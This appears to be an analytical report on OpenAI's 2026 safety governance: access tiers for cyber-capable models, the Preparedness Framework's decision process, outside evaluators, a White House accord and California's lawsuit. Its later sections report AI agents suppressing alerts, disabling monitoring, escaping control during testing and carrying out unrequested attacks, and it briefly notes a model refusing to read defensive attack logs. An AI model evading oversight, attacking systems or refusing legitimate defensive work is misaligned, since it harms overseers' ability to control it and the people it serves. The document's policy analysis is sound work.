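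### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

Two releases in November tested whether the tiers are consistent. The first was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical and which only organisations with Red access and a separate approval can use. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it also rated Critical, to the paying public.

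PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that OpenAI had put on open sale what it had just called too risky for general release, and that banks should now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. The capabilities do seem similar. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, Sol in 50.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5 per cent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Sol is the lighter of the two GPT-6.2 models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes it for everyday work.

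PYMNTS's argument leaves out refusals. OpenAI rates a model by what it can do without safeguards, but a criminal with a ChatGPT subscription gets the version that refuses. OpenAI also tightened GPT-6.2's default restrictions on risky cyber requests, and conceded that this limits some legitimate research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. A proportionate policy should produce stricter default refusals for a stronger model.

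The argument is more convincing about what happens when the refusals fail, which is a real concern given the regressions in GPT-6.2's jailbreak resistance. Anyone who gets past the refusals can use a Critical model without any vetting. Daybreak doesn't protect the public version of GPT-6.2, so OpenAI's public safeguards need to be strong enough to justify open access on their own.

Anthropic has used both designs. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, such as Mozilla. It later offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The later design lets far more people benefit, but it also blocks some who need the restricted capabilities. For example, Fable refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs.

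### An illustrative comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer could choose between these options. Suppose it has a model with a useful but dangerous cyber ability and could unlock that ability for a million ordinary users, for 10,000 vetted users or for nobody. One ordinary user in 100,000 is malicious, compared with one vetted user in a million. Of the million ordinary users, 50,000 defend computer systems, and each would use the ability to prevent $500 of damage a year. All but a negligible number of the vetted users are defenders.

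| | Open to everyone | Vetted users only | Nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Expected malicious users | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Damage that defenders prevent each year | $25 million | $5 million | $0 |

Limiting access to 10,000 vetted users reduces the expected number of malicious users from 10 to 0.01, a factor of 1,000. Picking 10,000 users at random would already reduce it to 0.1, so the checks account for only the last factor of ten. A small programme's clean record may therefore be due more to its size than to its vetting.

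Vetted access also gives up $20 million of defensive work to avoid 9.99 malicious users, which is worthwhile if the average malicious user would do more than about $2 million of extra damage a year. Closing the programme altogether would give up another $5 million of defensive work to avoid the remaining 0.01 malicious users, which is worthwhile only if that average is more than $500 million. Vetted access is therefore the best of the three choices if the average is between about $2 million and $500 million.

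The range is this wide only if the vetting is very good. If one vetted user in 10,000 were malicious, the programme would contain one malicious user on average. The upper limit would then fall from $500 million to $5 million, while the lower limit would hardly change. How well the vetting works therefore matters mainly when the alternative is to keep the ability closed, rather than to open it to everyone.

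Nobody could confirm a misuse rate of one in a million from the programme's own record. Even with no known misuse, a developer would need about three million customer-years to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low (by the statistical "rule of three"), which would take 300 years with 10,000 customers.

The damage figure is just as uncertain, and it differs between the two groups. People who deceive a vetting process are likely to be more capable than the average malicious member of the public, so each could do more harm. Suppose each malicious user had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage per malicious user would be $200 million, and vetted access would be justified. If the chance were one in 100, the expected damage would be $2 billion, and the developer should keep the ability closed.

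The comparison also overstates the loss to defenders who don't get access, because they can still use the standard version. If that version met 80 per cent of their needs, vetting would reduce defensive work by $4 million instead of $20 million. Vetting would then be better than open access if the average malicious user did more than about $400,000 of damage. A good standard version therefore strengthens the case for restricting the model's most dangerous features.

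A developer can further reduce the loss to defenders by doing some of the defensive work itself. By April 2026, OpenAI had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its Codex Security tool had helped fix over 3,000 serious flaws. Volunteers who maintain popular programs can get these fixes without needing permission to build exploits. Subsidies can also bring more defenders into the vetted group. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Neither scheme removes the complaints about exclusion and privacy, but both make strict limits on the most dangerous abilities easier to justify.

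### Why biology is different

Developers have also planned trusted access for biology. OpenAI did so around the release of ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard allowed for it. But public arguments for broad access mostly concern cybersecurity, for good reasons.

At the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI worries mainly about the volume of familiar attacks, so a few malicious users among thousands of defenders might not change much. In biology, by contrast, a single successful attack could be catastrophic. OpenAI also writes that there would be "few available societal safeguards" against a dangerous new pathogen, whereas a company can often patch its software or restore its files after a cyberattack.

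Unlocking cyber abilities also benefits more people than unlocking biological ones. Almost every organisation has computers to defend, and many need to know how an attack works to stop it. Far fewer people need detailed practical help with dangerous pathogens, and many of them work in laboratories that a developer could inspect. In terms of the illustrative comparison, restricting biological help would shut out fewer defenders, and each malicious user could do much more damage. Both are reasons for a smaller vetted group and stricter refusals for everyone else.

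A cautious rating can make these restrictions heavier than the evidence supports. The blogger thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but isn't confident that they don't. OpenAI rated them High. In other cases, it has treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This caution is sensible when the worst outcome is a pandemic, but it means some biologists will face refusals because of what a model might be able to do. The developer should therefore review the restrictions as its tests improve.

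Cyber misuse differs less from biological misuse as cyber capabilities grow. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI warns of "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, so one malicious user could be enough to cause a catastrophe there too. This would explain why OpenAI lets Blue customers use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals but requires Red for GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. It could also explain why Red is now largely closed to individuals.

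OpenAI's published reasons don't explain all of its access decisions. Users need Red access for reduced refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol, but only Blue access for the same on GPT-6 Sol. Organisations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, while any Red organisation can get GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, even though OpenAI rates both models Critical. OpenAI may have good reasons for each decision, such as special training that makes GPT-6 Cyber more likely to carry out attacks. The completion rates it published for GPT-5.6 show how much each tier unlocked. If it published the same figures for its newer models, outsiders could judge whether the stricter tiers are proportionate to the greater danger.

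## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Some risk of severe harm remains whatever safeguards and access tiers OpenAI chooses for a dangerous model. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept that risk. An internal group advises on the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

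### From two reports to one decision

The process starts with the Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests that OpenAI runs on every covered model before release. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, considering both the scores and how reliable the tests were. If SAG isn't sure, it can ask for slower research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

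For a model that has crossed a threshold, SAG also reads the Safeguards Report, and then weighs four things:

- how capable the model is in the Tracked Category;
- how that capability could lead to severe harm, with advice from experts where needed;
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work;
- the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including any public evidence of their safeguards.

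The benefits of releasing the model are not on this list. SAG has to judge whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it can reach one of three findings:

1. It is confident that they do, and recommends deployment.
2. It needs further evidence that the safeguards work.
3. They are not sufficient, and it recommends better safeguards or a different kind of deployment.

Even after the last finding, SAG advises OpenAI on how it could release the model, although the conditions SAG proposes could take months to meet.

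OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision and can consider benefits that SAG doesn't. Its leaders believe that wide access itself makes the world safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki argue for distributing the power of AI broadly. They compare AI safeguards to seat belts and better roads, which made cars safe enough for most people to use. Leaders who hold this view could accept more residual risk than SAG would, for principled as well as commercial reasons.

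OpenAI says the leadership can also decide without SAG so that the group can't "filibuster". An advisory group shouldn't be able to block a decision by never finishing its review, but a deadline would prevent that without letting the leadership skip the review. Emergencies don't justify skipping it either, because the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases.

SAG's members serve one-year terms, and the leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who often objects to releases could lose the position within a year. The leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group.

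The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the framework doesn't require either to approve a release in advance. If the board objects only after release, the model may already have given dangerous answers.

OpenAI keeps a record of SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so a leader who overruled SAG would probably find it hard to hide this from staff. The public has less protection because, for major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model, but not SAG's recommendation or whether the leadership followed it.

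In its November 2026 account of its safety processes, OpenAI says that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the board committee. These stages include early research, which version 2 does not cover. But "may" is weaker than the rule in version 2, which makes SAG responsible for assessing every deployment the framework covers.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

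OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer doesn't use comparable ones. Under the marginal-risk clause in version 2, the other developer must have developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must have rigorously confirmed this. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that whole capability area, but only if it:

- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
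- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is much like the one defenders made after the attack on Hugging Face. Refusals do little to stop a hacker who can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, but they still hinder honest users.

The main objection is that such clauses could lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI says it included the last condition to avoid one, and a developer that follows the clause can't start the race, because another developer has to be careless first. But the condition only prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. Suppose five developers have the same clause, and four of them have safeguards that score 8 on an invented 10-point scale. If the fifth releases a comparable model with a score of 2, each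 of the others could drop to 3 and truthfully claim to be more protective. If a developer publishes its model's weights and users can remove all the safeguards, the condition requires almost nothing of the others.

The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but its effect depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. If five developers each add 5 per cent to the original risk, each can call its own share small, although together they add 25 per cent. OpenAI also makes this judgement itself, when it may be losing customers to the less careful company. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is therefore probably the most useful of the three conditions, because regulators and competitors could then dispute OpenAI's reasoning.

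But OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. Baseline risk from other companies' models is one of the four factors SAG weighs in an ordinary decision, where none of the three conditions applies. SAG could conclude that a safeguard is sufficient partly because attackers have other options, and the public might never learn how much this affected the decision.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It has not announced an adjustment, and in *Path to Astra* it defended the release by saying its own safeguards were sufficient. It may already have had the opportunity to use the clause. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. If open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, some would have caught up with that model between June and September. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each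 launch during this period.

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on their rivals. OpenAI has a strict rule but allows an exception when a rival is careless. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets out what the company plans to do alone, but its promises to delay a model depend on where its competitors stand. Its minimum protections against known chemical and biological weapons apply whatever its rivals do, while OpenAI's exception has no such minimum.

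Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This clause is more flexible than OpenAI's because it has no comparable list of conditions. Meta's 2025 thresholds depend on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, Meta's model might not cross the threshold, so Meta wouldn't need to lower any safeguards.

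### Astra and the rule to halt

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified a Critical standard of safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework by then. Specifying the standard and updating the framework would have given outsiders something to compare with OpenAI's later decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it had specified |
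| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | A short list of security and monitoring measures |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week training pause, kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would revise the framework | More detailed rules for isolation and monitoring during research |
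| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | New safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical | A description of what safeguards for such a model must achieve |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | No new version of the framework |
| 29 September | Published guidelines for one type of training | A framework to "codify" the practices was still in preparation |

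OpenAI slowed development considerably but never stopped it entirely. On 7 August, it paused only the Astra work that failed to meet the new controls. Eleven days later, it reported that many workloads were still on hold, while some Astra training and testing had continued because they met the requirements.

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI described the pause as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. It didn't give the dates, so the pause may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. According to *The Free Press Journal*'s article *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company presents its changes as part of a wider tightening of standards. OpenAI doesn't mention the halt rule in any of its three announcements from 7 August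 to 1 September.

### What OpenAI specified for Critical models

*Path to Astra* gives the clearest statement of a Critical standard. It says OpenAI's safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. To guard against a misaligned model, it requires a very high standard of alignment and a second layer that can rapidly detect and contain harmful actions.

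For misuse, this is more a goal than a standard. It requires that users be unable to carry out the attacks that define the Critical threshold with Astra, but it doesn't specify how long the safeguards must resist a skilled red team, how many attacks the monitoring may miss or how sure OpenAI has to be.

The security measures are much more specific. In August, for example, OpenAI required that a break-in to one workload or supporting service not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks, which an engineer could test. OpenAI had therefore published part of a Critical standard before it restarted the large run, but that part was about containing models during research. The brief goal for misuse safeguards came four days after the restart and applied only to cybersecurity. OpenAI still hasn't published an equivalent for Critical biological capability.

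OpenAI has two reasonable arguments that this satisfied the halt rule. First, the rule applies to models that have reached Critical capability, and OpenAI didn't reach that conclusion about Astra until 1 September, the day it described the necessary safeguards. Second, the rule doesn't require the standard to be public or in the framework, so OpenAI may have had a complete internal version by 28 August.

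The first defence makes the rule depend on when OpenAI finishes its assessment. A model can be dangerous before its developer confirms it, and OpenAI knew by 7 August that Astra might already have crossed the threshold. In version 2, OpenAI also required additional safeguards during development for models that it only forecast would become Critical, though that passage doesn't require a halt. The defence is weaker still for the run that restarted on 28 August, because OpenAI was training future versions of Astra and had good reason to expect them to be at least as capable.

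The defence based on an internal standard could be correct, but outsiders can't check it. A developer's promise to stop until it has written a standard has little value if nobody else can tell whether it has done so. This matters more because OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. It said it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but didn't report in that post what SAG had recommended or whether the board committee had reviewed the decision.

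OpenAI's own account emphasises that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited the most advanced cyber features, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs after 1 September. A company that ignored its framework would not have made these sacrifices, so the Critical rating did affect OpenAI's behaviour. But this does not show that OpenAI followed the specific rule it had written for that rating.

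Zvi Mowshowitz had warned in April 2025 against leaving these safeguards so late. OpenAI had less than four weeks between its first warning about Astra and the release. AISI's findings about Astra's unrequested attacks became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. They show why a critic might want somebody other than OpenAI to decide whether the evidence is complete, though they don't prove that the release was unsafe.

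OpenAI was still turning its new practices into rules at the end of September. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that its guidelines of 29 September covered only reinforcement learning and excluded internal and external deployment. They therefore did not define a Critical standard for misuse safeguards, which matter mostly after release. OpenAI has since rated more models Critical, still without a new version of the framework.

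### The four outside evaluators

In September 2026 Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each evaluator's access depends on what OpenAI agreed to in its contract.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
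| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; a broader test of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with a further eight planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

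The agreements concern loss of control, not misuse. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four will test whether a terrorist can get past the biology refusals, whether OpenAI would notice a malicious customer, or whether its vetting works. Better monitoring of models might also help catch malicious users as a side effect. OpenAI still depends on outside testers it invites separately, such as AISI and SecureBio, to test its misuse safeguards.

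Some terms in Apollo's agreement make it difficult for OpenAI to suppress a finding without anyone noticing. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

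They don't help with evidence that Apollo never sees. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which of its staff Apollo can interview. In many cases it also approves the members of the research teams. Mother Jones concludes that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of the work. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but most of the terms it criticises come from the announcements themselves.

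thezvi is more positive, and calls the four organisations good choices. But he argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised, because they are short, don't include OpenAI's internal chat system and limit whom the evaluators can talk to. He also points out that none of the four will perform what he sees as an evaluator's main job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The decision to restart training before publishing a Critical standard for misuse is exactly the kind of decision such a check would cover. Transluce may come closest in 2027, when OpenAI plans to give it information on how test results affect release decisions.

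Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also considered the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and they warned that the new structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

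METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, but more access would not solve everything, because somebody also has to read what they find. The three people who spent six days investigating the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Six people with four months should do better, although they will have a broader question to answer.

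### The White House Accord

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. The two-page document asks companies to set up four layers of control:

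1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

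On paper, the accord therefore covers misuse more fully than the four evaluator agreements do. An auditor examining how a company controls biological risks would have good reason to test its models' refusals and its monitoring of users. But the accord sets no standard for how well those safeguards should work, and a company could interpret the first layer mainly as a duty to measure what its models can do. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment.

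The accord has no legal force. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Companies can choose their own auditors, and no official can stop a release if an auditor finds a problem.

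The accord makes an outside evaluator a standard part of each company's controls, while version 2 of OpenAI's framework leaves outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion. Under the accord, the board committee is also supposed to make sure that problems get fixed, whereas version 2 only lets it review decisions and ask for information. The chief executive still has the final say on accepting the remaining risk, because the evaluator only reports on the controls.

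### California's lawsuit

Unlike an evaluator, a court could overrule OpenAI's leadership. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the evaluator agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims under general state law. One is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

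Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that these are cases in which OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own reports, including an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

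OpenAI replied in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour since the incident. Similar incidents at other companies support OpenAI's view that rules should cover the whole industry, but they don't show that its own precautions were adequate. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

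California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count the violations differently, but the other remedies would probably matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it operates. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

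These remedies deal with loss of control and would not directly require stronger refusals, better detection of malicious customers or stricter vetting. But the claim about misleading statements could eventually affect misuse too. If a court decides that a developer can break the law by overstating how safely it tests its models, a state could make a similar argument about a developer that overstates how well its refusals work. OpenAI's voluntary promises would then carry some legal risk, although the company could reduce that risk by promising less.

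At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press. Coaching someone to attack another person is closer to misuse than anything in the California case, but it is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.
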